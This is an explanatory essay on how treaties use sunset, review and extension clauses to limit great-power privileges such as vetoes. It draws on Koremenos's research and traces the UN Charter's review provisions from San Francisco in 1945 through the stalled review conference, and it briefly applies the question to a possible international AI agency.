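# Sunset, Review and Extension Clauses for Great-Power Privileges in Treaties

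## What sunset, review and extension clauses are, and why states write them

Most treaties bind their parties to the same rules, but some give one or a few powerful states a right that the other parties lack, called a great-power privilege. It may be a veto, which lets one state block a decision that the others support. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) has one. It may be a weighted vote, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a country's votes grow with the money it subscribes and the United States has the most. Or it may be an exemption, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons but sets no date by which the five recognised nuclear powers must give theirs up.

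Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of international agreements and trained coders to record how each one works. Her working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) uses an early version of the sample, with 142 agreements. She found that 21 per cent gave their members unequal procedural rights, such as votes or powers to monitor. The share was about 32 per cent among security agreements, 29 per cent among economic agreements and zero among human rights agreements. Only 2 per cent of the whole sample were "profoundly" unequal, a category where the Security Council veto would presumably belong. In the book that grew out of the project, Koremenos (2016) argues that when a venture depends on the money or power of large states but includes small ones, the large states want extra rights before they will contribute more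 than their share.

The small states often want a promise that the privilege will end, or at least that the parties will review it. The same bargain could come up in an AI agency, meaning an international body with authority over advanced artificial intelligence. No body with such powers exists yet. If one is created, the United States and China would probably want a veto, and the other states would have an obvious reason to ask for a time limit on it.

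### Three clauses and their default outcomes

Negotiators have three main ways to write a promise of this kind. They differ in the default outcome, which is what happens if states have agreed on nothing by the deadline.

| Clause | How it might read | If states agree on nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The veto ends after ten years unless the parties vote to renew it. | The veto ends. |
| Review clause | The parties shall meet after ten years to examine the veto. | The veto stays. |
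| Extension clause | After ten years the parties shall decide whether this treaty continues, and for how long. | It depends on the rest of the text. |

A sunset clause requires those who want to keep a privilege to act, while a review clause leaves that to its opponents, who have to convene the meeting, agree on a change and ratify it. If they fail at any of these steps, the privilege continues. An extension clause can put the burden on either side, because some agreements renew automatically at the end of a term and others continue only if the parties decide to extend them. Drafters who require a decision but don't specify what happens without one leave their successors with a legal dispute when the deadline arrives.

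The effect of a sunset clause also depends on whether it ends the veto alone or the whole treaty. If only the veto lapses, a deadlock over extension hurts only the state that holds it, but if the whole treaty lapses, a deadlock hurts every party. Even the states that most dislike the veto may well vote to extend the treaty with the veto intact, because they don't want to lose the treaty.

As Koremenos points out, customary law presumes that a treaty lasts indefinitely unless its parties write otherwise, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules, presumes that there is no right to withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on the matter. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) counts thirteen articles of the convention that deal with ending or leaving treaties, and these apply where the negotiators made no rules of their own. A state that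 wants a privilege to end therefore has to get a clause saying so into the text. In *Duration and termination*, the international lawyer Anthony Aust calls the subject important but often neglected, and warns against leaving it until the end of the talks.

### Five questions to ask of any such promise

1. What was the privilege? A veto over every decision is a bigger thing to give up than a few extra votes.
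2. What did the parties promise about its end: a date, a meeting, or a decision still to come?
3. Who decided when the time came? It could be all the parties, a smaller council, or the privileged states themselves.
4. By what majority did they decide? If the decision needs the privileged state's consent, that state in effect has a second veto, over the loss of the first.
5. What happened if states agreed on nothing?

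The effect of a required majority depends on what happens if the vote fails. A two-thirds rule protects a privilege that continues by default, but makes a privilege that expires by default harder to keep.

### Why both sides sign

A great power that accepts a time limit on its privileges has its veto or extra votes from the first day, while the new organisation is settling its rules and habits. The limit takes effect much later, when another government will probably be in office, and the great power may doubt that the limit will ever take effect. The other states can't get better terms today, since the great power can refuse to join, but they expect to bargain from a stronger position in ten or twenty years, or at least to know by then how much harm the privilege does them.

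Each side's bargaining power depends on its outside option, which is what it can get by leaving or staying out of the agreement. A state with a large army, market or technology does tolerably well alone, so others believe its threat to stay out. A small state usually needs the treaty more. Its request for a deadline makes most sense if it expects to have a better outside option by then.

The coffee trade had a bargain of this type, though the states that dominated it were not great powers. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price, and a country's quota also fixed its voting weight. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted more flexible terms. She thinks the fight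 over shares would have been intractable without an end date. A limited term with renegotiation settled it by giving the Latin Americans the quotas they wanted for the time being and the Africans a date on which to reopen them. States redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of exports under quota fell from 39.2 per cent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one.

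The end date also suited the United States, the strongest state in the negotiations. It imported coffee, but it joined because it feared that collapsing prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it would quite likely have refused an agreement of indefinite length. A great power can want a time limit for itself because it doesn't know how long the deal will be worth keeping.

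Deadlines also make deals easier for a more general reason. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then enforce the one they have chosen. A long future helps with enforcement because a cheat has more to lose, but it makes bargaining harder because the terms will last, which gives each side more reason to hold out for good ones. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements. Those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as finite-duration and other short-term agreements. Some of that gap may come from the subject and not the clause, since states may choose short terms for easy matters, but the direction is what Fearon's argument predicts. The result also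 suggests that negotiators may include a time limit mainly to get a treaty agreed, rather than to end the arrangement later.

### Koremenos's account: a trial period

The best-known theory of why states limit the length of their agreements comes from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001). It starts from the premise that states often can't tell how an agreement will divide its gains until they have lived under it. A limited term lets them sign before they know, then renegotiate once they have seen the results.

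She works this out in a formal model. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it. Suppose two states can produce a benefit of 10 a year by cooperating, and each would get 4 a year on its own. Neither knows whether the rules will give it 8 or 2. On average it would get 5, which beats 4, but a cautious government won't commit for fifty years on those odds. If it gets 2, it loses 2 a year compared with acting alone, or 100 over the life of the treaty. With a five-year term, the most it can lose is 10. After five years both states know who got what, and the one getting 2 can say it will go back to acting alone unless the terms change. The other would then drop from 8 to 4, so it has good reason to offer something like an even split.

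The more uncertain states are about how the gains will be divided, the more they should want a limited term with renegotiation. What Koremenos calls noise, meaning swings in the results unrelated to the agreement, weakens this incentive. If noise dominates, the parties learn little from five years of experience, and renegotiation is hardly worth the trouble. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) describes the same device as a form of insurance. States use finite terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

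Koremenos's main case study in 2001 was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties gave it a first term of 25 years. She argues that they faced the kind of uncertainty in her model and adopted the solution it predicts. Her argument concerns why the treaty had a fixed term. It doesn't follow that the parties will use what they have learned to trim anyone's privilege when the term ends, and the theory offers little basis for predicting which way the treaty's provisions will change.

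### How many treaties have an end date

The full sample contains 234 agreements, concluded between 1925 and 2004, from the United Nations Treaty Series, the collection in which UN members must register their treaties. Koremenos took all the agreements under certain subject headings in four fields (economics, the environment, human rights and security), put them in random order and checked each against her rules for inclusion. One group of coders judged what problem the states were trying to solve, and another recorded the treaty provisions, so that judgments about the problem would not influence how the provisions were coded.

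Koremenos writes that international agreements have a finite duration "more often than not". According to her book, the share is over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. This surprised people in her discipline, who tended to assume that states show they are serious by committing themselves permanently. She argues instead that a finite term can make a commitment more credible, because uncertainty is a major reason why states break agreements, and a state that can revise a deal in a few years has less reason to break it now.

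These figures are weaker evidence about privileges than they look. Every agreement counts once, so a short bilateral pact on surplus farm produce weighs as much as a major arms control treaty. The sample leaves out informal agreements and agreements between a single state and an international organisation. Most of the agreements in it set up no intergovernmental body, which a veto or weighted vote generally requires. The coders worked from the texts, so they recorded that a treaty had a term but not what states did when it ran out. A treaty can also have an end date without any promise that a privilege inside it will shrink.

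Some clauses may also be written without much thought. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) quotes a study of several hundred preferential trade agreements, which found that most take a sizable majority of their content word for word from an earlier agreement, and at least a hundred take 80 per cent or more from a single one. Trade agreements have long standard chapters, so this may not apply to a clause about a veto, which negotiators will have fought over. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every deadline reflects a strategy.

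### The opposite expectation: lock-in

Work on institutional lock-in suggests instead that those whom the rules favour will use the rules to keep them. The simplest case is a veto over changes to the treaty, since its holder can block the veto's removal. A privileged state also has gentler means. Stephen Krasner, whose work Koremenos reviews in her 2009 paper, argued that a powerful state can choose who takes part in a negotiation, dictate the rules of the game or change what the other states stand to gain. All three would help a state whose own privilege is under review.

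In the invented example above, the unlucky state got a better deal after five years because it could still earn 4 on its own. If it had meanwhile closed its own programme, let its experts go and come to rely on the treaty, it might earn only 1 alone. Its share of 2 would then be worth keeping, so the favoured state would not need to offer anything more, and both sides might sign an extension on the old terms. Neither side would have cheated, and both would know exactly how the gains are divided, but that knowledge would not help the unlucky state.

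Exit terms, some of which Huikuri (2023) compares, can have a similar effect. A member can leave the IMF at any time. A party to the Paris Agreement on climate change could not withdraw during the first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. A state that has to wait 20 years for the full benefit of leaving gains little leverage at a review by threatening to leave.

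States also write these clauses out of habit. *Design in Context* (2014) criticizes theories like Koremenos's for leaving out the agreements that states already have with one another, which should influence the terms of the next one, including its length and exit clause. If so, a privilege that has worked once becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, whether or not the balance of power that produced it still holds.

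Neither account treats the wording of the clause as decisive. LobeLog's *Iran and the Nuclear Sunset Clauses*, a commentary on the 2015 nuclear deal, argues that whether restrictions outlast their end date depends on whether the parties still think the bargain serves their national interests. That seems right, but the clause does determine what each party gets if they disagree, and so how much the dissatisfied parties must accept. Koremenos and the lock-in view disagree mostly about whether the weaker side gains or loses bargaining power in the years before the deadline. The African coffee growers could point to larger harvests each time the quotas came up for renegotiation, but a state that has spent those years depending on a great power's technology might have no comparable gain to bargain with.

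## The UN Charter in 1945: the promise of a review

Fifty states met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the Charter of the United Nations. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had already agreed at Yalta in February that the Security Council could take no decision, except on procedure, without the votes of all its permanent members. Many of the other delegations tried to narrow this veto, the Charter's most contested provision, but had little success. Instead, they got a promise that the members would consider, about ten years later, whether to hold a conference to review the whole Charter.

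### The League's many vetoes and the UN's five

The drafters were reacting to the League of Nations, which had worked by unanimity. James (2024) recounts in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that every state represented at a meeting of the League's Council or Assembly could block a substantive decision, which allowed up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and left the League. Wartime leaders blamed the League's failure on its having too many vetoes, its inability to command a military response, and the absence of the United States. When Stalin argued for a broad veto, he brought up the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union for attacking Finland.

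James thinks the veto was less settled in 1945 than histories often suggest when they treat it as a fixed condition of great-power membership. The number of vetoes, their holders and their scope all remained open until the last days of the conference. Delegates also weighed the veto against other disputes, such as who should govern Poland and whether to admit Argentina, so perhaps nobody wanted the whole package that resulted. James quotes the South African judge Richard Goldstone, who has no doubt that China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States would have stayed out if there had been no veto. Goldstone is probably right, but that doesn't settle which decisions the veto had to cover or how long it had to last, and the smaller states pressed on both.

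### How the permanent members answered

According to the University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference*, the smaller nations wanted to restrict the veto, give the General Assembly more power and let it interpret the Charter, but they generally failed on all three.

Much of the argument was about disputes that had not yet led to fighting. Letting a single state stop the Council from trying to mediate was harder to accept than letting a great power block the use of troops. The great powers disagreed about how far the veto reached. Time reported during the conference that they considered the Yalta formula inviolate, but that the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to publish an "interpretation" that would go a small way towards meeting the objections. The Soviet Union held to the letter of the agreement. In early June it gave way on one point, so no permanent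 member can stop the Council from discussing a dispute. The permanent members kept their veto over recommendations and any stronger action. James regards the limits on the veto as an important part of the compromise, because they helped to make the UN a place for discussion and persuasion.

The great powers defended their position in a joint statement. One argument raised during its drafting on 26 May was that the veto was no "new right", because permanent members of the League's Council had always had one, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945). This was true, but small states had also had a veto in the League. The Charter made it a great-power privilege by leaving it to only five states.

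The five's stronger argument was that they would carry most of the burden of any military action and could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. They also pointed out that they could not act alone, because a decision needed seven votes in a Council of eleven, so at least two elected members had to agree. The argument about military burdens doesn't obviously justify a veto over mediation, which commits no troops, but the five argued that an inquiry or a recommendation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

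Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, put the question to a vote with an amendment to exempt the Council's conciliation work from the veto. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent, as Evatt reported to his acting prime minister in a cable of 13 June, *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945). New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba supported him. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval". It was also evidence that few states would vote against the great powers. Even if all 15 abstainers had joined him, he would have had 25 votes to 20, short of the two-thirds majority the conference's rules required.

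### The offer of a tenth-year review

Delegations that could not narrow the veto in 1945 wanted a chance to revisit it. Canada proposed a conference in the tenth year and joined Brazil in proposing one between the fifth and tenth years. These proposals would have guaranteed a meeting but set no date for ending the veto. Many small states also wanted the conference to set its own rules, including how its results would be ratified. This mattered more than when it met, because a conference with that power could have removed the veto without the consent of the states that held it.

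The United States would not accept this. On 8 June Hamilton Fish Armstrong, an adviser to its delegation, warned a subcommittee that the United States would not ratify a Charter under which a review conference could change the responsibilities of the major powers. The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record the American delegates' discussion of the problem the next morning. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official in charge of the American drafts, argued that the country could not join unless it could control amendments. Another official suggested that Nelson Rockefeller, who dealt with the Latin American delegations, should stress this to them.

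The threat was believable because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and two leading members of its Foreign Relations Committee, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, were delegates at San Francisco. The smaller states had seen how the League fared without the United States, and most of them had no better alternative to the proposed organisation.

The tenth-year review came into the American position during that same meeting. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, began by opposing any fixed date for a conference, because the states pressing for one were those that thought the Charter inadequate. By the time the meeting ended, 68 minutes after it started, he had put forward a four-point programme:

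1. Support a provision for withdrawal.
2. Restore the provisions on suspending and expelling members.
3. Stand firm on the veto over the ratification of amendments.
4. Agree to put the calling of a review conference on the Assembly's agenda in the tenth year.

Rockefeller thought he could manage the remaining opposition with a programme like this. He had struggled to move the Latin American governments while Washington had nothing to offer them. Stassen was less patient with Australia and Belgium. He accused their delegates of misrepresenting the Charter, and had told them not to stay in San Francisco and spoil it for everyone else if they couldn't accept it.

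The delegation took no final decision that morning because the Secretary of State was absent, but the Charter contains the second, third and fourth of Stassen's points. Stassen had thus offered the small states a review together with a rule that let each permanent member block any change that came out of it. The delegates seem to have understood this. When someone asked what a small state gained by joining, Pasvolsky said that it could take part in a conference to amend the Charter. He had already made clear that the United States must control the result.

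### Articles 108 and 109, step by step

The Charter has two amendment procedures. Under Article 108, the General Assembly adopts amendments. Under Article 109, a general conference of all the members, each with one vote, reviews the Charter and recommends changes. The same ratification rule applies to both.

| Step | Votes needed under the 1945 text | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|
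| The Assembly adopts an amendment (Article 108) | Two-thirds of all UN members | No |
| States call a review conference at any time (Article 109(1)) | Two-thirds of all UN members, and any seven members of the Security Council | No |
| States call one at the Assembly's tenth annual session (Article 109(3)) | A majority of all UN members, and any seven members of the Security Council | No |
| The conference recommends a change (Article 109(2)) | Two-thirds of the conference | No |
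| The change takes effect (Articles 108 and 109(2)) | Ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member | Yes |

Article 109(3) made a review easier to start in two ways. If no conference had met by the tenth annual session, the proposal to call one went onto the agenda automatically. The Assembly could then approve it by a simple majority instead of two-thirds, which meant 26 votes instead of 34 with the UN's 51 original members.

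The phrase "any seven members" removed the veto from the calling of a conference, so four permanent members could oppose one and still lose. All five together could prevent it, because the Council then had eleven seats, six of them elected, and seven votes had to include at least one permanent member. Article 109(1) now requires the votes of any nine members, as the World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* explains in making the case for a conference. The Council has had fifteen seats since the 1960s, ten of them elected, so the elected members could supply the nine votes by themselves.

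None of this affects the last step, ratification. A permanent member can block an amendment by not ratifying it, without voting against it, giving reasons or meeting a deadline. Each state ratifies by its own constitutional procedure, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 96 senators had voted in 1945, 33 could have stopped an amendment that every other government had accepted.

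Once two-thirds of the members, including the five permanent members, have ratified an amendment, it binds every member, even those that voted against it. Other members can therefore acquire obligations they never accepted, but a permanent member can't. Armstrong objected that a conference might alter the responsibilities of the major powers. Any state could reasonably worry about such a change to its own responsibilities, but the Charter protected only the five permanent members from it.

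Article 109(3) is a review clause that leaves the Charter unchanged by default. It did not oblige the members to hold a conference, or a conference to discuss the veto. Many people nevertheless thought it promised more. Time summed up the result as a future convention "to review and amend the charter within ten years". A recent opinion piece, Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, describes a bargain in which the delegates accepted the Charter's faults temporarily, on condition that a review conference met within ten years. It quotes John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the American delegation and later Secretary of State, acknowledging that the Charter had won acceptance only because of a provision assuring "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience".

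Dulles's statement supports the claim that small states signed partly because of the review, but not that they had a guarantee, since the text provides only an opportunity. Some of them took it seriously. Iraq's delegate, who had been at San Francisco, said in the 1955 United Nations debate on the subject that his country had been promoting a review every year for the past five years. At that session the Assembly approved a conference in principle but set no date.

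### Leaving when an amendment fails

A small state that could neither remove the veto nor refuse an amendment might at least want the right to leave. The League's Covenant had let any member leave after two years' notice, and had a separate provision for members that rejected an amendment. At the American delegation's meeting of 9 June, Rockefeller remarked that Ecuador had changed its mind about withdrawal because the great powers insisted on a veto over amendments. Stassen thought they could not get that veto through the conference without some provision for withdrawal.

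The State Department minutes show that they disagreed about how to do it. The Soviet Union had proposed a withdrawal clause, and the British preferred a sentence confined to members that could not accept an amendment. The Belgian delegate, Henri Rolin, had instead drafted a statement for the conference's records, which described withdrawals as regrettable but inevitable if the organisation could not keep the peace, or could do so only at the expense of justice. Pasvolsky called it "a monstrosity". Vandenberg read it aloud with such theatrical emotion that the delegation applauded. Connally argued that a statement in a report would have no legal force and that the right to leave should be in the Charter itself. Dulles answered that the Charter's silence was what counted, and that the United States Constitution was silent on withdrawal too. The comparison was not entirely reassuring, since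 the Union had gone to war in the 1860s to stop states from seceding.

The conference took the course Dulles defended. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the responsible committee recorded an interpretation, which the conference approved. Under this interpretation, members had a duty to continue cooperating, but the organisation would not compel a state to remain if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw. Some of Rolin's language survived. The committee added that a member could also leave if an amendment changed its rights and obligations and it could not accept the change, or if an amendment won the necessary majority in the Assembly or a general conference but then failed to secure ratification.

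In the second case, the members vote to curb the veto and a permanent member refuses to ratify. The conference gave the majority no way to overcome the refusal, but it recognised that the disappointed states might leave. This has some legal value, because the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal gives way when there is evidence that the parties meant to allow it. But it gave those states little bargaining power. Pasvolsky had pointed out on 9 June that the UN, unlike the League, could take action concerning states that were not members. A small state that left in protest at the veto would lose its vote and its chance of a Council seat, and the Council could still act against it. The permanent members knew that such a state would be worse off outside the UN than inside it.

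### Temporary privileges without a date

The Charter also contains privileges that its drafters did mean to be temporary, mainly in a short chapter entitled "Transitional Security Arrangements". The drafters described circumstances in which these privileges would no longer be needed, or relied on the passing of the postwar settlement, instead of setting an expiry date.

Article 106 covers the period before the Security Council has forces to call on. Under Article 43, members were to sign special agreements making troops available to the Council. Until those agreements came into force, Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had issued the Moscow Declaration of 1943, were to consult with one another and with France about joint action to keep the peace on the UN's behalf. The arrangement ends when enough agreements are in force "in the opinion of the Security Council"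 for it to take up its military responsibilities. As permanent members, the five can each veto the finding that would end their interim role.

The Security Council has never had reason to make that finding, because no state has concluded an Article 43 agreement. In the late 1940s the great powers could not agree on the size and make-up of the forces. Article 106 is still in the Charter some eighty years later. It has done little harm, since joint action under it requires the five permanent members to agree, and when they agree they can usually act through the Council. But the article's expiry depended partly on the permanent members themselves, and none of them lost anything by the delay.

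The other temporary provisions concern the defeated states of the Second World War. Article 53 normally forbids regional alliances to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, but it makes an exception for measures against an "enemy state", meaning any state that had been an enemy of a Charter signatory during the war. The exception lasts until the UN, at the request of "the Governments concerned", takes over responsibility for preventing further aggression by that state. Governments that benefit from the exception have little reason to make that request. Article 107 adds that nothing in the Charter invalidates action that the responsible governments took or authorised against such states as a result of the war. Article 107 has no end condition, apart from its place in a chapter on transitional arrangements.

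These exemptions benefited the wartime allies generally, not only the permanent members, though the great powers that occupied Germany and Japan had the most use for them. The reason for them faded as the former enemies joined the UN: Italy in 1955, Japan in 1956 and the two German states in 1973. In December 1995 the General Assembly recognised that the "enemy state" clauses had become obsolete and stated its intention to begin deleting them under Article 108. No state voted against. At the 2005 World Summit, heads of state and government resolved to delete the references from Articles 53, 77 and 107. (Article 77 concerns territories taken from enemy states.)

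The clauses are still in the Charter. An Assembly resolution cannot change it, and nobody has taken the amendment through the Assembly and two-thirds of the world's legislatures. The likely reason is indifference rather than strong support for the clauses. Governments have little to gain from a separate ratification campaign over words they regard as obsolete, and many would rather wait for a larger reform of the Security Council. Under a sunset clause with a date, the exemption would have expired through the same indifference.

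In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke of a possible Japanese military response to an attack on Taiwan. According to press reports, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo then cited the enemy-state clauses and claimed that founding members of the UN, including China, could take military action without the Council's authorisation if Japan returned to a policy of aggression. That reading is strained, because Article 53 deals with regional arrangements and Article 107 with action resulting from the Second World War. Japan's foreign ministry reportedly replied that the Assembly had declared the clauses obsolete thirty years earlier, and that China had voted for the resolution.

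## The Charter review conference that never met, 1955 to 2026

Some states sought a review conference before 1955, when the proposal for one was due to come before the General Assembly. In 1946, at the Assembly's first session, Cuba proposed a general conference under Article 109, and Australia moved a resolution criticizing how the permanent members had used the veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, answered with a speech that another delegate took as final proof of the need for a conference. The Assembly did not call one, but it asked the permanent members to make every effort not to let the veto hold up the Council's work. An Argentine proposal in 1947 led only to further study.

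The Soviet Union cast dozens of vetoes in the UN's first decade, many of them to block new members, which can join only on the Council's recommendation. Italy and Ireland waited years for admission. The Western states did not need a veto to keep out Soviet allies because they could outvote them. In June 1948 the US Senate passed a resolution, drafted largely by Arthur Vandenberg, that is best known for opening the way to NATO. It also urged the permanent members to give up the veto voluntarily on peaceful settlement and the admission of members. If other efforts to strengthen the UN fell short, the Senate wanted a review of the Charter "at an appropriate time".

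### What Washington wanted from a review

John Foster Dulles, who thought the prospect of a review had helped win acceptance for the Charter, became Secretary of State in January 1953. The State Department's *Questions pertaining to the projected United Nations Charter review conference (1953–1954)*, a list of its planning papers, begins with a memorandum from that March. In August, Dulles told the American Bar Association that the United States would favour a review conference, and called the Charter a pre-atomic document.

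In the autumn of 1953 the Assembly's legal committee discussed how to prepare for the vote. Six countries, including Canada and the Netherlands, wanted to invite every government to submit preliminary views on a review by March 1955. According to the committee's report to the UN General Assembly (1953), some delegations favoured technical studies but did not want to link them to a review. Belgium, Colombia, France and Mexico moved to delete the invitation. Other delegations opposed the whole exercise as an indirect attack on the unanimity rule, which was then the usual name for the veto. The Assembly settled on publishing documents, including a *Repertory of Practice* that analyses how UN bodies have applied each article. According to the United Nations, the main purpose of the *Repertory*, which is still in use, was to help the Assembly decide whether to hold the conference.

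The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for the delegation to the 1955 session, set out American aims for a Charter review. Officials hoped for some agreements on procedure that needed no amendment and a few amendments that world opinion might induce the Soviet Union to ratify, but they did not intend to rewrite the Charter. They thought that even if nothing changed, a review would show how flexible the Charter was and how far sovereign states were willing to commit themselves.

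American officials wanted the Assembly to decide in principle to hold a review conference but leave the date open. They preferred to wait until at least 1957 because 1956 was an election year, and nobody could forecast conditions that far ahead. A conference in bad circumstances, they thought, would "almost certainly prove counter-productive". The United States also had no firm position on any particular amendment, so it instructed its delegates to stay out of debates on substance. The simple majority that Article 109(3) allowed was available only at the 1955 session, and a decision in principle would use it while leaving the difficult questions for later.

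The officials acknowledged that other governments shared little of their interest. Most of those governments blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies rather than the Charter, and they expected the Soviet Union to refuse any change to the veto. The anti-colonial and poorer countries wanted amendments on economic, social and colonial matters. The officials thought these unlikely to be ratified by all the permanent members, "quite aside from the USSR", which can only have meant that one or more of the Western powers would block them.

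Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France were the strongest opponents of a decision to hold a conference, and Washington tried to win them over. In mid-September the British handed over a draft, which the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* reproduces. Under this draft, the Assembly would find it "desirable" to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and a committee of eleven could take until 1960 to suggest a time. The American counter-draft committed the Assembly to a conference under "auspicious international circumstances" and called for a report in 1956. The final text combined the firm decision the Americans wanted with the open date the British wanted.

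The British also wanted the two countries to be the only sponsors, so that nobody else could alter the wording. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Eighth Meeting of the Delegation to the Tenth Session* (1955) record an American delegate saying on 13 October that only his own delegation had much enthusiasm for a review. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, was personally very enthusiastic, but largely because the two or three years before a conference would offer chances to expose and embarrass the Soviet Union. Lodge and his colleagues wanted to put pressure on the Soviet veto, and none of them suggested that the United States give up its own.

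### The vote of November 1955

The Assembly adopted the plan on 21 November 1955 as resolution 992 (X). It decided that a general conference to review the Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to consider the time, place, organisation and procedures and to report in 1957. The sponsors, by then seven, had first proposed a committee of eighteen members, and India and Egypt asked for thirty. The sponsors then opened the committee to every UN member, partly because they expected a large group of states to join the UN within weeks.

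Delegates had understood that the text committed them to little. Sir Pierson Dixon, for Britain, assured the UN General Assembly (1955) that there was no danger of a rush into a conference, since the committee could report in 1957 that the time had not yet come. But India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, objected to the word "shall" because it would bind future sessions. He said the appropriate time "may be in 100 years; it may be in two years", and he would have accepted a text that said a conference "might" be held.

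Menon also objected more generally, in a speech on 17 November to the UN General Assembly (1955), comparing people who want to revise a constitution every ten years with children who keep pulling up a sapling to see whether it is growing. He argued that practice was already changing the Charter. The Council had come to treat a permanent member's abstention as compatible with the "concurring votes" that the text requires, so a permanent member could let a decision through without supporting it. He also suspected that if relations between the powers ever became good enough for a conference, governments would no longer want one.

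Sir Leslie Munro of New Zealand disagreed. He said that if the Assembly decided nothing, it would in effect be declaring that the review procedure no longer had any value. His argument helps explain why the sponsors, who were trying to keep the promise of 1945 from lapsing, insisted on a decision they had no plan to carry out soon.

The Swedish delegate doubted that circumstances would be favourable in two years, or that anyone would then be able to say when they would be. He correctly predicted that the Assembly would postpone the conference in 1957 "and perhaps several times". Denmark pointed out that any state could have proposed an amendment under Article 108 during the previous ten years, but none had. It saw no prospect of abolishing the veto, because no permanent member would agree.

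The smaller states were more divided over the veto than their complaints in 1945 might suggest. Iraq's delegate recalled that most delegations at San Francisco had opposed it and had accepted it only because the alternative was no United Nations. Bolivia's delegate thought that no Latin American delegation accepted it without reservation. But he worried that if the great powers gave up the veto in exchange for votes weighted by size, small states would lose their equality in the Assembly, an outcome he called monstrous. Denmark also expected a fight over weighted votes. A state with one vote among sixty could reasonably prefer a veto it disliked to a conference that might reconsider how many votes each state should have.

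Syria proposed an amendment to remove the decision in principle and have the committee consider whether a review was desirable at all. The Assembly rejected it by 35 votes to 14, with 9 abstentions, then adopted the whole resolution by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Syria voted against. The Soviet delegate said the Charter was fully adequate as it stood, a review could not improve confidence between states, and his government would take no part in the committee. Afghanistan, Denmark, Iceland, India, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Yemen and Yugoslavia abstained, and several of them had said the timing was wrong.

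Article 109(3) also required the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. The Council agreed on 16 December in *Resolution 110 (1955)*, by nine votes to one with one abstention. Its five permanent members divided as follows.

| Permanent member | Assembly, 21 November 1955 | Council, 16 December 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| China (the government in Taipei) | For | For |
| France | Absent | Abstained |
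| Soviet Union | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | For |
| United States | For | For |

France had walked out of the Assembly over its decision to discuss Algeria but kept its place in the Council. Its abstention there, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, is consistent with the doubts that Washington had reported in the summer. The Soviet Union voted against the resolution but could not block it, because the veto did not apply to this step.

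### A committee that kept postponing

The new body, known as the Committee on Arrangements, only had to find a date. In 1957 it asked for more time, and the Assembly told it to report again by 1959. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959) shows that the committee did little work. It held its third and fourth meetings on successive days in September 1959, almost four years after the Assembly created it.

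Ghana, Ceylon and the Philippines wanted to fix a definite date for the conference. Most other speakers thought a review would be useful but that the time was not right, and hoped that coming talks between the powers would improve the atmosphere. Afghanistan's delegate saw no need for a drastic review and suggested using Article 108 to change the size of bodies such as the Trusteeship Council.

The Soviet Union had dropped its boycott and now took part, alongside Poland and Romania, to argue that the committee should be wound up. The three delegations also objected that no one could properly discuss the Charter without the People's Republic, since the government in Taipei still held China's seat. The committee voted by 71 to none, with 9 abstentions, to recommend that it continue until 1961 at the latest, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on arrangements for a conference*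 (1959) records the resolution that followed on 20 November.

Postponement suited nearly everyone. Supporters of a conference kept the committee alive, and doubters didn't have to attend a conference. Governments that voted to disband the committee would have been admitting that the promised conference would never happen, and setting a date would have led to a confrontation with the Soviet Union, which would not ratify the results. The condition about auspicious circumstances made postponement easy because it didn't define them, so any government that preferred to wait could find something wrong with the international situation.

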